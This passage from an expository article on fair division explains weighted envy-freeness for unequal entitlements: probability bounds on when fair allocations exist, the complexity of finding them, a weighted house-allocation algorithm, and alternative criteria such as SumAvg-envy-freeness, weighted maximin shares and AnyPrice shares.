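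4. Each good is worth more than m/r to Ann with probability at least 1 − βm/r. Her values are independent, so this is true of all m goods with probability at least (1 − βm/r)^m, which is at least 1 − βm²/r.

With uniformly distributed values, β is 1. For five goods (m = 5) and a weight ratio of 100 (r = 100), the cut-off m/r is 0.05, and the values of all five goods exceed it with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. The simpler formula 1 − βm²/r gives 75 per cent. If m grows more slowly than √r, then m²/r tends to 0 and a fair allocation almost certainly does not exist.

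These figures are cautious, because the proof allows Ann's bundle to be worth as much as m, while uniform goods are worth only 1/2 on average. We can do better by noting that she can spare a particular good only if she values it at no more than 1/r of all the others together. The others are worth (m − 1)/2 on average, so as long as m − 1 is at most r, this has probability (m − 1)/(2r). There are m goods that could qualify, and so a fair allocation exists with probability at most

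m(m − 1)/(2r).

For five goods and a weight ratio of 100, the probability that a fair allocation exists is at most 10 per cent. This upper bound is close to the exact probability for small problems. For two goods and a ratio of r, the bound is 1/r and the exact probability is (1/r)(1 − 1/(2r)). For three goods and a ratio of 10, the bound is 30 per cent and the exact probability is 26 per cent.

The same reasoning also gives an estimate when the number of goods, m, is close to √r. If m = c√r and r is large, Ann can spare c²/2 goods on average. The number she can spare approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare independent events, so she can spare at least one with probability about 1 − e^(−c²/2). Ben almost always accepts a good she can spare, so a fair allocation exists in about 39 per cent of cases with √r goods, 86 per cent with 2√r and 99 per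 cent with 3√r.

### With enough goods, Ben takes what Ann hardly wants

Taking turns, which works for large groups with a bounded weight ratio, needs far more than √r goods here. Ben makes one of the first two picks and then waits until Ann has about r goods. He picks his own favourite, which Ann may well want too. With 30 goods and a ratio of 100, Ann's bundle is worth about 15 to her, so she has no weighted envy only if she values Ben's good at 0.15 or less. This happens in about 15 per cent of such problems, although a fair allocation exists in more than 95 per cent of them.

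Manurangsi and colleagues instead give Ben every good that Ann values below a threshold τ, and give Ann the rest. With uniform values, about a fraction τ of the goods fall below the threshold, and each is worth less than τ to Ann, so she values Ben's bundle at less than about τ²m. She can give up goods worth about m/(2r) without envying Ben, so a threshold of order 1/√r is low enough. The choice doesn't depend on Ben's values, so to him the goods are a random sample and make up about a fraction τ of his total value. With τ of order 1/√r, this is far more than the 1/(r + 1) he needs.

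In the proof, the threshold is the value below which a good falls with probability

p = αμ/(2√(r + 1)),

where μ is the mean of the distribution. For uniform values and r = 10,000, both p and τ are about 0.0025. If there are 40,000 goods, each person values the whole collection at about 20,000, and Ben's entitlement is about 2. He receives about 100 goods, which are worth about 50 to him and about 0.125 to Ann. Both are satisfied with plenty to spare.

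It remains to show that large deviations from these averages are unlikely. For large r, Ben can have weighted envy only if his total value is more than 1.5 times its average or his bundle is worth less than half of its average. Ann can have it only if her total value is less than half of its average or Ben receives more than 1.5 times as many goods as expected. By the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, each of these events becomes exponentially unlikely as the averages grow. The slowest-growing average is the number of goods Ben expects to receive, mp, which is a constant times m/√r. So m has to grow faster than √r, since otherwise Ben may receive nothing.

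The constants in the proof are loose. With uniform values and a ratio of 10,000, about 30,000 goods are needed to bring the sum of the four failure probabilities below 1 per cent, but by the estimate above, a fair allocation exists 99 per cent of the time with about 300. The threshold is too low for 300 goods, because Ben would get only 0.75 of them on average. When m is well above √r but well below r, it is simpler to give Ben the one good that Ann values least. Once m is much larger than r, one good is no longer enough for him, and the threshold method gives him more.

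The threshold method gives Ann a reason to lie, because she would get everything by claiming to value every good highly. Garg and colleagues' lottery removes that incentive, but it needs many more goods here. It gives Ben at most a 2/(r + 1) chance of winning any one good, so with 100 goods and a ratio of 10,000, he has at most a 2 per cent chance of winning anything.

### Compared with identical goods

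If the goods are identical and r is a whole number, Liu and Xiao's divisibility condition requires m to be a multiple of r + 1. The table compares the smallest such m with the number of goods required when values are independent. The third column gives only an order of magnitude. The last column estimates, for uniform values, the smallest number of goods at which a fair allocation exists at least half of the time.

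| Weight ratio r | Identical goods: smallest number that works | Independent values: order of magnitude (√r) | Uniform values: goods for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 101 | 10 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 100 | about 120 |

With independent values, a fair allocation also stays likely as goods are added, whereas 102 identical goods fail where 101 succeed.

The saving in goods depends on there being a good that Ann finds nearly worthless and Ben wants. It is not enough for the goods to differ from one another, because if Ben valued every good exactly as Ann does, the values of their bundles would have to be in exact proportion to their weights. When values come from a continuous distribution, the probability that any division achieves this is zero, however many goods there are.

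### What if Ann values everything?

The square root also depends on how often Ann's values are close to zero. The theorem assumes that the density is at least α everywhere between 0 and 1, so with enough goods, some are bound to be worth almost nothing to her.

If every good is worth at least 1/2 to Ann, she will envy Ben for having one unless her own bundle is worth at least r/2. That takes at least r/2 goods, so the number needed is again of order r. With a ratio of 10,000, they need more than 5,000 goods.

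In an intermediate case, each value is the larger of two uniform draws, so low values are possible but rare. The chance that a good is worth x or less is x², so the least valuable of m goods is worth about 1/√m to Ann. She can spare it if 1/√m is at most m/r, so m must be of order r^(2/3), which is about 460 when the ratio r is 10,000.

The number of goods needed can also be much smaller than √r. If each good has a one in ten chance of being worthless to Ann, then 50 goods include at least one that is worthless to her with probability 99.5 per cent, however large her weight is. So in practice, the size of an organisation's claim may matter less than whether some of the goods are worthless to it.

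### One heavy agent among many

The theorem covers only two agents and leaves open the case of one heavy agent among many equal ones. In the related work of the October 2026 paper, Manurangsi still cites only the analysis by Manurangsi and colleagues for unequal weights. But the two-agent arguments extend to part of this case.

Suppose that one agent has weight r and the other n − 1 agents have weight 1. Each light agent needs at least one good, and the heavy agent must value each of these goods at m/r or less. The expected number of goods she values this low is at most βm²/r. When n is large, a fair allocation is therefore unlikely unless m is at least of order √(nr).

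If r is much larger than n, this many goods are also enough. With uniform values, 4√(nr) goods will do when r is at least 16n:

1. Select 2(n − 1) goods that the heavy agent values at no more than m/(6r). On average there are about 2.7n such goods, so in a large group there are almost certainly enough.
2. Divide them among the light agents, two each. The selection depends only on the heavy agent's values, so the light agents' values for these goods are still independent random draws. By Manurangsi and Suksompong's theorem on two goods per agent, the light agents can very probably share them without envying one another.
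3. Give everything else to the heavy agent. Her bundle is worth nearly m/2 to her, and r times any light agent's bundle is worth at most m/3, so she has no weighted envy.
4. Each light agent divides the value of the heavy agent's bundle by r, which leaves about m/(2r), or at most 1/2. Two goods shared without envy are worth about 1 or more to her, so she has no weighted envy either.

For n = 100 agents and a weight ratio of r = 10,000, √(nr) is 1,000, and this method uses 4,000 goods. Garg and colleagues' bound, of order (n + r) log n, is about 46,500, ignoring constant factors. The two-agent argument does not settle the cases where r is smaller than n or where several agents have large but different weights.

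### When the agents partly agree

The threshold method relies on Ann's and Ben's values being independent. If they dislike the same goods, it can leave Ben with far too little. Suppose that Ben's value for each good is Ann's value multiplied by an independent random factor. In the example with 40,000 goods and a ratio of 10,000, the goods below Ann's threshold are worth to her only about a sixteenth of what she could give up. They make up about the same small fraction of Ben's total value as of Ann's, so he gets about a sixteenth of his entitlement.

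A fair allocation can still exist in that model with on the order of √r goods. Ben needs a good that Ann can only just spare and that he likes noticeably more than she does. With several times √r goods, there are several that she can only just spare, and he has a fixed chance of liking each of them enough. Choosing that good requires both people's values, whereas the threshold uses only Ann's.

The known guarantees are weaker when agents' values agree in more general ways. Garg and colleagues' bound, which allows correlated values, requires the number of goods to grow faster than r when there are two agents. *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (2026) shows that an envy-free allocation is likely with enough goods, however the agents' values for the same good are correlated, provided that no two agents have essentially the same values up to scale. That result is for ordinary envy-freeness,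 so it doesn't show how the number of goods needed grows with the weight ratio.

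## How hard is it to find out whether a fair allocation exists?

The theorems on random values give the chance that a typical problem has a fair allocation, but heirs want to know whether one exists for their particular estate. The simplest way to find out is to try every allocation. Each of the m goods can go to any of the n agents, so there are nᵐ complete allocations. Chakraborty and colleagues could try them all in their simulations because even the largest problems had only about two million.

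Each extra good multiplies the number of possible allocations by the number of agents. Five agents and 20 goods have about 95 trillion allocations, which would take a computer three years to check at a million per second. With 30 goods it would take almost 30 million years, so the experiments use only small instances.

Checking one proposed allocation is quick, since it takes only n(n − 1) comparisons. The difficulty lies in finding the right one.

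### Splitting numbers into equal halves

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and whether one exists is the open question of P versus NP.

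Finding out whether an envy-free allocation exists is NP-hard even for two agents with equal weights, as Lipton, Markakis and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *On Approximately Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods*. Suppose that Ann and Ben value every good exactly alike. An allocation is then envy-free only if both bundles have the same value. Goods worth 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 3 total 28, so giving one agent 7 + 4 + 3 = 14 splits them evenly. Deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum is the partition problem, which is NP-hard.

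Equal weights are a special case of arbitrary weights, so a method that handled all weights would also solve the partition problem. Liu and Xiao use this argument to extend every hardness result for equal weights to weighted envy-freeness.

The problem is no easier for particular unequal weights, such as 2 and 1, which the argument does not cover. Suppose we want to split goods worth 10 in total into two halves of 5. We add one good worth 10 and another worth 25, and give Ann weight 2 and Ben weight 1. The total is now 45, so a fair allocation must give Ben exactly 15 and Ann 30.

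Ben cannot take the good worth 25, and the original goods are worth only 10 together, so he must take the new good worth 10 and original goods worth exactly 5. A weighted envy-free allocation therefore exists if and only if the original goods can be split into two sets of equal value. The same construction works for any whole-number weight ratio r if the larger of the two new goods is worth 5(3r − 1).

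### Small numbers are easier

The partition problem is hard only when the values are long numbers. If Ann and Ben value 40 goods at whole numbers from 0 to 10, there are over a trillion allocations, but each person's total is at most 400. A program can take the goods one by one and keep a list of the possible pairs of values that Ann and Ben place on their own bundles. Many allocations give the same pair, so the list never has more than 401² = 160,801 entries.

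The program uses the weights only at the end, when it checks whether some pair gives both people their weighted shares. The search therefore takes as long for weights of 100 and 1 as for equal weights.

*Fair and Efficient Allocations* (Bu and Tao, 2026) uses a table of this kind for any fixed number of agents with equal weights. The table records every agent's value for every bundle, so it has (T + 1)^(n²) cells, where T is the largest total value. This is manageable for two agents. For five agents with totals of 400, the table would have about 10⁶⁵ cells, far more than the roughly 10²⁸ ways to allocate 40 goods among them. The method still runs in polynomial time for five agents, but only in the sense that the exponent stays at 25 as the number of goods grows.

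### Few agents or few goods

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in some quantity k if the running time is at most a function of k, however large, multiplied by a fixed power of the input size. All the explosive growth then depends on k, and the rest of the problem can become large without much harm. Bliem, Bredereck and Niedermeier (2016), in *Complexity of Efficient and Envy-Free Resource Allocation*, studied how the number of agents, the number of goods and the number of different values affect the equal-weight question. Liu and Xiao classify the weighted one in the same way:

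| Agents' values for the goods | In general | Fixed-parameter tractable in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, the same for all agents | polynomial time | (not needed) |
| 0 or 1, differing between agents | NP-hard | number of agents, or number of goods |
| Any size, the same for all agents | NP-hard, even for two agents | number of goods |
| Any size, differing between agents | NP-hard, even for two agents | number of goods |

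The first row is easy because the goods that everyone values at 1 are identical and the others are worthless, so the whole-number condition for identical goods gives the answer.

In the second row, agents either approve or disapprove of each good, and they differ in which goods they approve. In *Envy-free Allocations with Individual Payments*, Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues (2026) credit the hardness result for this case with equal weights to *Fair assignment of indivisible objects under ordinal preferences* (2013).

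That earlier paper also notes that a fixed number of goods makes exhaustive search polynomial, because nᵐ is then a fixed power of n. With eight goods, however, the power is the eighth, so doubling the number of agents multiplies the work by 256. Fixed-parameter tractability promises more than this, and a short argument shows why it holds for a small number of goods:

1. An agent who wants any of the goods must get at least one that she wants, or she will have weighted envy towards its owner. If more than m agents want something, no allocation is fair.
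2. The other agents value everything at zero and never have envy. They can still be useful as owners, because goods in the hands of a heavy agent cause less weighted envy. If k agents want something, they take at least k goods between them, so at most m − k of the indifferent agents can own anything. It is enough to consider the heaviest m − k.
3. At most m agents are left, so there are at most mᵐ allocations to try.

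With eight goods, this is at most 16.8 million allocations, however many agents there are. Without the argument, there would be 10¹⁶ allocations with 100 agents.

Liu and Xiao reach the same conclusion by writing the question as an integer program, a list of linear inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Their approach also covers a small number of agents with 0/1 values. With three agents, there are only 2³ = 8 types of good, according to which of the agents want it. Goods of the same type are interchangeable, so the only unknowns are how many of each type each agent gets. That makes 24 unknowns for 20 goods and 24 for 20,000. The condition that agent i does not envy agent j becomes

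w_j · (value to i of her own goods) ≥ w_i · (value to i of j's goods),

which is linear in the unknowns. A theorem by Hendrik Lenstra says that integer programs are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of unknowns. The time it guarantees grows roughly like pᵖ for p unknowns, however, and 24²⁴ is about 10³³. The theorem proves that a large number of goods is not the obstacle, but its guarantee is no use for planning a real computation.

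Having few agents does not help in the same way when values can be of any size, because with just two agents the question already includes the partition problem as a special case. Bredereck and colleagues note that the equal-weight question is W[1]-hard in the number of agents even when the values are small enough to write in unary. A fixed-parameter algorithm for it would therefore give one for every problem in W[1], which complexity theorists consider unlikely.

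### One house each

Bredereck and colleagues prove that the equal-weight question stays NP-hard when there are as many goods as agents, but their proof relies on agents who want none of the goods. If every agent wants at least one good, each must get exactly one, so the problem becomes house allocation. That problem can be solved in polynomial time for any values and weights, even when there are more houses than agents.

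Gan, Suksompong and Voudouris (2019), in *Envy-Freeness in House Allocation Problems*, solved house allocation for equal weights. Their method links each agent to her favourite houses and looks for a matching, which gives every agent a different house linked to her. If there is none, some group of agents is linked to fewer houses than it has members. No envy-free allocation can use those houses, because somebody in the group would miss out and envy the person who got one. The method removes those houses and repeats with the rest.

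With unequal weights, removing a contested house would be a mistake, because a heavier agent might be able to hold it without causing envy. Dai and colleagues instead remove individual house-owner pairs, which they call assignments. Agent i scores the assignment of house h to agent j by its virtual-house value, v_i(h)/w_j. The method runs as follows.

1. List all n · m assignments.
2. Find each agent's highest-scoring assignments among those that remain. If none of them gives a house to the agent herself, strike them all out. Whatever house she received, she would have weighted envy towards the owner in any of these assignments. Repeat until every agent has one of her own assignments among her highest.
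3. Link each agent to the houses in those assignments of her own, and look for a matching. If there is one, it is weighted envy-free, because every agent has an assignment that she scores at least as high as any other remaining one.
4. If there is no matching, find a minimal over-demanding group, one that contains no smaller over-demanding group. Strike out the assignments that link its members to their houses, and return to step 2.
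5. If fewer assignments than agents remain, no weighted envy-free allocation exists.

Suppose a family of four and two couples share four houses, with each household weighted by its size. Each cell gives the household's value for the house, followed by the house's score if the family owns it and its score if a couple owns it.

| | House A | House B | House C | House D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family (weight 4) | 12: 3 or 6 | 5: 1.25 or 2.5 | 4: 1 or 2 | 2: 0.5 or 1 |
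| First couple (weight 2) | 10: 2.5 or 5 | 8: 2 or 4 | 6: 1.5 or 3 | 3: 0.75 or 1.5 |
| Second couple (weight 2) | 10: 2.5 or 5 | 8: 2 or 4 | 3: 0.75 or 1.5 | 6: 1.5 or 3 |

The family's highest score is 6, for a couple owning house A. The family can't score 6 with any house of its own, so we rule out giving A to either couple. The family's highest remaining score is 3, for owning A itself. Each couple's highest is now 4, for a couple owning B. We therefore link the family to A and both couples to B.

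No matching exists because both couples want B, so we rule out giving B to either of them. The first couple's highest remaining score is 3, for C, and the second couple's is 3, for D. The family gets A, the first couple C and the second couple D, while B stays empty. The family scores its own house at 3 and the couples' houses at 2 and 1. Each couple scores its own house at 3, the family's at 2.5 and the other couple's at 1.5, so nobody has weighted envy.

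With equal weights, the same three households have no fair allocation. All of them like A best, so Gan and colleagues' method removes it, then removes B for the same reason. The family and the first couple both like C best of the remaining houses, so the method removes C too, leaving one house for three households. In the weighted problem, only the family can receive house A.

The group in step 4 has to be minimal. In the first round of the example, all three households together also form an over-demanding group, since they are linked to only two houses. Striking out the assignments of the whole group would take A away from the family, and the method would wrongly report that no fair allocation exists. Gan and colleagues give a similar warning for equal weights.

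When the group is minimal, no fair allocation uses an assignment struck out in step 4. Agents linked to the same house must have equal weights. Otherwise, the heavier agent would score the house higher if the lighter agent had it than if she had it herself, so it could not be among her highest-scoring assignments. Now suppose a fair allocation used one of the struck-out assignments. Because the group is minimal, some member left without a linked house must be linked to a house that another member received. The two have the same weight, so the first envies the second, which contradicts fairness.

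The method's running time is of order n³m² for n agents and m houses. With 100 agents and 120 houses, that is about 14 billion steps, up to a constant factor, while there are about 10¹⁸⁰ possible allocations. When several fair allocations exist, the method finds one for which no other fair allocation would give somebody a better house without giving anybody a worse one.

The method does not extend to bundles. An agent who can receive any set of goods has 2ᵐ possible bundles instead of m houses, so the list of assignments becomes exponentially long. Bundles can also overlap, so a matching that gives every agent a different bundle may assign the same good to two agents. Even when each agent receives one house, Liu and Xiao prove that deciding whether a fair assignment exists is NP-hard under the looser fairness criterion they propose.

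## Is dividing by the weight the right test?

Weighted envy-free allocations are often rare and can be hard to find, so some researchers have questioned the test. They have proposed loosening the comparison between agents, splitting the heavier agent's bundle into parts, or dropping comparisons altogether.

### Why divide by the weight?

Dividing by the weight works for any positive weights and gives ordinary envy-freeness when they are equal. Chakraborty and colleagues call the definition "mathematically natural". In 2013, *Fair assignment of indivisible objects under ordinal preferences* had already suggested the same rule for unequal entitlements. Under this rule, an agent with half of another's entitlement envies him only if she values his bundle at more than twice her own.

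Other ways of using the weights can give odd results. Suppose we divided by the square root of the weight instead, and the investors' ten equally useful hours could be cut at any point. Alice, Bob and Charlie would get about 4.6, 2.7 and 2.7 hours. Alice could then get six hours by signing up as three investors with weight 1 each, because each of the five equal investors would get two. If we divide by the weight itself, she gets six hours either way.

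For groups, the per-head comparison makes most sense for goods that people use up, such as doses of a medicine. It makes less sense for shared goods, such as a kitchen that all four people in a house can use.

### Two objections

Liu and Xiao object that weighted envy-freeness lacks two properties that most fairness criteria have. One of them, which they call inheritability, requires that an allocation that is fair without weights also be fair with them. In their example, two agents with weights 1 and 2 divide two identical goods. Giving each agent one good is envy-free if we ignore the weights, but the agent with weight 2 is envious if we count them.

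The other property, exchange elimination, requires that swapping bundles remove envy. In the same example, the two bundles are identical, so the heavier agent still has weighted envy after a swap.

Neither failure is clearly a fault. Inheritability is a sensible requirement for a criterion meant to be weaker than envy-freeness, but weights change what each agent is owed. An even split of identical goods is always envy-free, so any test with this property has to accept one whatever the weights are. Yet if a will leaves a daughter twice as much as a nephew, an even split is unfair to her. Weighted proportionality lacks inheritability for the same reason.

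Swapping bundles may not remove weighted envy, because the complaint is about proportions. If a shareholder with two shares gets the same dividend as a shareholder with one, she has a grievance that exchanging the two cheques would not settle. The objections are stronger in practice, because people still have to divide the goods when no allocation is weighted envy-free.

### Accepting whichever test is easier

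Liu and Xiao propose a criterion that they call SumAvg-envy-freeness. Agent i envies agent j only if she fails both tests, meaning that she values j's bundle above her own and also finds it worth more per unit of weight. An allocation is therefore SumAvg-envy-free if, for every pair of agents,

v_i(A_i) ≥ min(1, w_i/w_j) · v_i(A_j).

All envy-free and all weighted envy-free allocations pass. Swapping the two bundles also removes the envy, because an envious agent always values the other bundle above her own.

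Some allocations pass the newer test even though they are neither envy-free nor weighted envy-free. In Liu and Xiao's example, two agents with weights 1 and 10 both value one good at 5 and another at 10. If the heavier agent takes the better good, she has no ordinary envy. The lighter agent has no weighted envy, because per unit of weight he values his own bundle at 5 and hers at 1. No allocation in this example is envy-free or weighted envy-free.

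The new criterion is much easier to meet. In Liu and Xiao's experiment with eight goods, weighted envy-free allocations were rare, but a SumAvg-envy-free allocation existed in 98.02 per cent of instances with five agents, 90.59 per cent with six, 69.81 per cent with seven and 27.90 per cent with eight.

These rates are high because every comparison uses the laxer of the two conditions. That is the weighted condition when an agent compares himself with a heavier one, and the ordinary condition when he compares himself with a lighter one. Heavier agents therefore lose the extra protection that their weight was meant to give them. If two agents with weights 1 and 100 divide 100 identical goods, a split of 50 each passes, although the heavier agent's exact share is about 99.

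We can work out what each agent is still sure to get by adding up her conditions, as in the proof that weighted envy-freeness implies weighted proportionality. With additive values and a complete allocation, agent i has at least

v_i(M) / (the sum over all agents j of max(1, w_j/w_i)).

This guarantees the lightest agent her full weighted share. For the heaviest agent, every term in the sum is 1, so she is guaranteed only 1/n of the total, as if all claims were equal. In the facility example, Bob and Charlie are still guaranteed a fifth each, while Alice's guarantee falls from three fifths to one third.

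With eleven equally useful slots, the only division that passes gives Alice five and the others three each. This gives her 45 per cent of the slots, although she paid 60 per cent of the cost. Giving her seven slots and the others two each would be much closer to their shares of the cost, but it fails because Bob and Charlie have both kinds of envy.

SumAvg-envy-freeness also becomes easier to satisfy as the weights become more unequal. Suppose Ann and Ben share two goods, with values drawn uniformly at random, and Ann's weight is r times Ben's, where r is greater than 1. If Ann takes her favourite, Ben objects only if he values it more than r times as much as the other good, which has probability 1/(2r). A SumAvg-envy-free allocation therefore exists with probability 1 − 1/(2r), which is 75 per cent for r = 2 and 95 per cent for r = 10. The corresponding figures for weighted envy-freeness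 are 37.5 and 9.5 per cent. In Liu and Xiao's simulations, a wider range of weights also made SumAvg-envy-free allocations more common.

Liu and Xiao reply that they offer SumAvg-envy-freeness as a fallback for when no weighted envy-free allocation exists, not as a replacement for the weighted test. They compare it to envy-freeness up to one good, a standard relaxation for equal claims in which any envy disappears once one good is removed from the envied bundle. This comparison is generous to SumAvg-envy-freeness, because an allocation that is envy-free up to one good always exists, and any shortfall is at most the value of one good. A SumAvg-envy-free allocation may not exist, for example when two agents want a single good, and one that does exist can leave the heavier agent in the example above 49 goods short.

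Finding such an allocation can also be harder. Dai and colleagues' method for houses relies on the fact that agents can compete for the same house only if their weights are equal. Under the new criterion, a heavier and a lighter agent can both rank the same house first, and the lighter one may accept the heavier one getting it, so the method can no longer rule that house out. Liu and Xiao prove that the house problem becomes NP-hard, even with only two different weights and three different values. In their proof, some agents must take a house they value at 1 while other agents hold houses that the first group values at a large number M. The first group accepts this only if the other agents have weight M. The problem can still be solved in polynomial time if all agents have the same values or if all values are 0 or 1.

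### Splitting the heavier agent's bundle

Another approach treats a claim of weight 2 as two claims of weight 1. Chakraborty and colleagues mention a stricter variant based on this idea, which splits the bundle of an agent with double weight into two parts and compares each part with the lighter agent's bundle.

An allocation can fail the variant even when the bundles match the weights exactly. Farhadi and colleagues describe an agent who is entitled to a third of five goods, which she values at 4, 4, 4, 3 and 9. If she gets two of the goods worth 4, she has 8 of her 24 points, or a third, and the other agent has 16. But however his bundle is split, one part includes the good worth 9, which is more than her 8, so the allocation fails the variant. Farhadi and colleagues use the example to show why duplicating agents is a bad idea, since at least one of three equal agents with these values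 would get 7 or less.

The variant makes sense if the weight counts people who each want goods of their own. If a parent collects for two children and one of the goods is a bicycle, only one child can ride it at a time, and its value does not spread evenly over both. For most other purposes, the variant is too strict or too awkward:

- Weights of 2 and 3 would require splitting both bundles, one into two parts and the other into three. Districts with 3,001 and 1,000 residents would need thousands of parts, and no number of parts is right if the ratio is irrational.
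- Even checking a proposed allocation can be a partition problem, since a bundle worth exactly twice as much as i's own has to split into equal halves.
- If everybody gets one house, one part always contains the whole house. The lighter agent's condition is then the same as in ordinary envy-freeness, and her smaller weight makes no difference.

### Measuring each bundle against a share

Other researchers avoid comparing bundles. Babaioff and Feige (2024), in *Share-Based Fairness for Arbitrary Entitlements*, define a share as a minimum value that depends only on an agent's own valuation and entitlement. An allocation is fair if every agent gets at least their share. The simplest share is the proportional share, but we can't always give it to everyone.

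An agent can check whether she received her share without knowing who got the other goods. But this test gives her no grounds for complaint if someone else does much better, as Bob does in the earlier example where Charlie gets only the noon slot.

Farhadi and colleagues built their test on the maximin share, which Eric Budish introduced in 2011 for equal claims. Each agent imagines dividing the goods into n bundles and receiving the worst one. Her maximin share is the most that she can secure in this way. This does not work for unequal claims, because with ten identical goods and entitlements of 90 and 10 per cent, the heavier agent's maximin share would be only five goods. The weighted maximin share corrects this:

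WMMS_i = the maximum over all allocations (A_1, …, A_n) of the minimum over j of (w_i/w_j) · v_i(A_j).

To find her weighted maximin share, agent i divides the goods among the agents so that, by her own values, the smallest value per unit of weight is as large as possible, and multiplies that smallest value by her own weight. In the example with five goods, if she keeps the good worth 9, the other agent gets 15, which counts as 7.5 after adjusting for his double weight. If she instead keeps two goods worth 4 each, he gets 16, and both bundles count as 8, so her weighted maximin share is 8. This share never exceeds her proportional share. Every complete weighted envy-free allocation gives all agents at least their proportional shares, and therefore at least their weighted maximin shares.

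Sometimes no allocation comes close to meeting even this weaker standard. Suppose a minor claimant is entitled to 1 per cent of three goods and a major claimant to 99 per cent.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Weighted maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor claimant (1 per cent) | 1 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Major claimant (99 per cent) | 49.5 | 49.5 | 1 | 99 |

The minor claimant gets nothing of value unless she has good 1 or good 2. If she gets either one, the major claimant is left with at most 50.5, about half of his share. Farhadi and colleagues extend this example to n agents and prove that no method can guarantee everybody more than 1/n of their share. Letting the agents take turns picking their favourite goods, with the heaviest going first, always guarantees 1/n. If no good is worth more to an agent than her whole share, everybody can get at least half.

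### A test on eBay bids

Farhadi and colleagues argue that such examples are unlikely in practice, and tested this with real bids from eBay. For each problem they picked m categories of goods at random and set each agent's value for a good to a randomly chosen bid in its category. They used n = 10, 50 and 200 agents, with the number of goods ranging from n to 2n in one series and from n to n² in another. They had no real data on entitlements, so for every combination of n and m they drew 1,000 sets of weights from a uniform distribution and reported the worst result. Even in the worst of the 1,000 cases, every agent got at least their weighted maximin share unless the number of goods was very close to the number of agents.

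Reporting the worst case makes this a demanding experiment, and the bids are more realistic than identically distributed random values because some categories are expensive for everyone. But weights drawn uniformly at random do not produce an agent entitled to 99 per cent of the total, the kind that causes trouble in the theory. Among 200 agents with such weights, the heaviest is usually entitled to about 1 per cent.

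The researchers also estimated the shares with heuristics, including local search and random allocations. A share is a maximum, so an incomplete search can only underestimate it, which makes an allocation look fairer than it is. They say the true guarantees are very close to their estimates. The experiment is good evidence that weighted maximin shares are usually attainable when weights are moderately unequal.

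### A share based on prices

Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2021), in *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements*, criticise the weighted maximin share for being too small in some cases and too large in others. An agent entitled to 99 per cent of 100 identical goods has a weighted maximin share of zero if there are 101 agents, because any division leaves someone with nothing. Her share therefore depends on how many people split the remaining 1 per cent.

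They propose the AnyPrice share instead. An agent's budget is her entitlement, as a fraction of 1. An adversary sets the prices of the goods, which must add up to 1, and she buys the best bundle she can afford. Her AnyPrice share is the value she can be sure of whatever the prices are. The agent with 99 per cent can always afford the 99 cheapest goods, so her share is 99, regardless of the number of other agents.

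Babaioff and colleagues illustrate this with five goods worth 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 to an agent who is entitled to two fifths.

1. If the good worth 2 costs at most 2/5, she can buy it.
2. Otherwise the remaining goods cost less than 3/5 in total, so the two cheapest of the three goods worth 1 cost less than 2/5 together, and she can buy those.
3. If each good is priced at a fifth of its value, she cannot afford more than 2, so her AnyPrice share is exactly 2.

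The share can also be defined without prices. It is the largest value z for which some lottery over bundles, each worth at least z to her, includes no good with probability higher than her entitlement. In the example, she can draw the good worth 2 with probability 2/5 and each of the three pairs of goods worth 1 with probability 1/5, so no good appears with probability higher than 2/5.

Like the weighted maximin share, the AnyPrice share is never larger than the proportional share, and it can be much smaller for an agent with a small weight. In their later paper on weighted fairness notions, Chakraborty and colleagues consider two agents with weights 0.4 and 0.6 who both value one good at 40 and another at 60. Giving the first agent the good worth 40 and the second the good worth 60 is weighted envy-free. But if each good is priced at 0.5, the first agent cannot afford either, so her AnyPrice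 share is zero, although her weighted maximin share is 40. An allocation that gives both goods to the second agent therefore passes the AnyPrice test.

The same paper uses three identical goods and weights of 4, 1 and 1 to show how much the standards differ. The exact shares are 2, 0.5 and 0.5 goods.

| Test | Divisions that pass (heaviest agent first) |
|---|---|
| Weighted envy-freeness | none |
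| SumAvg-envy-freeness | 1, 1, 1 |
| Weighted maximin share | 1, 1, 1 |
| AnyPrice share | 2, 1, 0 or 2, 0, 1 or 3, 0, 0 |

The weighted maximin share favours the lighter agents here, because the lowest value per unit of weight stays at zero until each of them has something. The AnyPrice share guarantees the heavier agent two of the three goods, because she can afford two at any prices. It guarantees the lighter agents nothing, because at some prices they can't afford any. Whenever goods are identical, any allocation that meets the AnyPrice test gives every agent at least her exact share rounded down, but one that meets the weighted maximin test may not.

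### How much of a share everyone can get

Two agents can always both receive their AnyPrice shares. With three or more, this is sometimes impossible, even when entitlements are equal, but Babaioff and colleagues proved that everybody can get at least three fifths of their share. An agent with an entitlement of b_i is also guaranteed the fraction 1/(2 − b_i) of her share, which exceeds three fifths when b_i is above one third and reaches 91 per cent when b_i is 90 per cent. The proof uses an auction in which the entitlements serve as budgets. In each round, the highest bidder takes whichever goods she wants and pays her bid for each one. An agent can bid in a way that secures the guaranteed fraction, whatever the others do.

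More recent work looks for conditions under which everyone can have the whole share. Ezra and Garbuz (2026), in *Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents*, proved that this is possible if the entitlements add up to at most 1 − ε and each of them is at most

ε² / (2048 · log(8/ε)).

If entitlements add up to 1 and each is small enough, we can reduce them all by the fraction ε and give everyone the share that belongs to their reduced entitlement. A huge population of small claimants therefore loses little, but the limit on each entitlement is far too low to be practical. With ε = 0.1, no agent may hold more than about one part in 900,000 of the total. Ezra and Garbuz also proved that for small ε no limit above 13ε would be enough, so the result cannot extend to agents with large entitlements.

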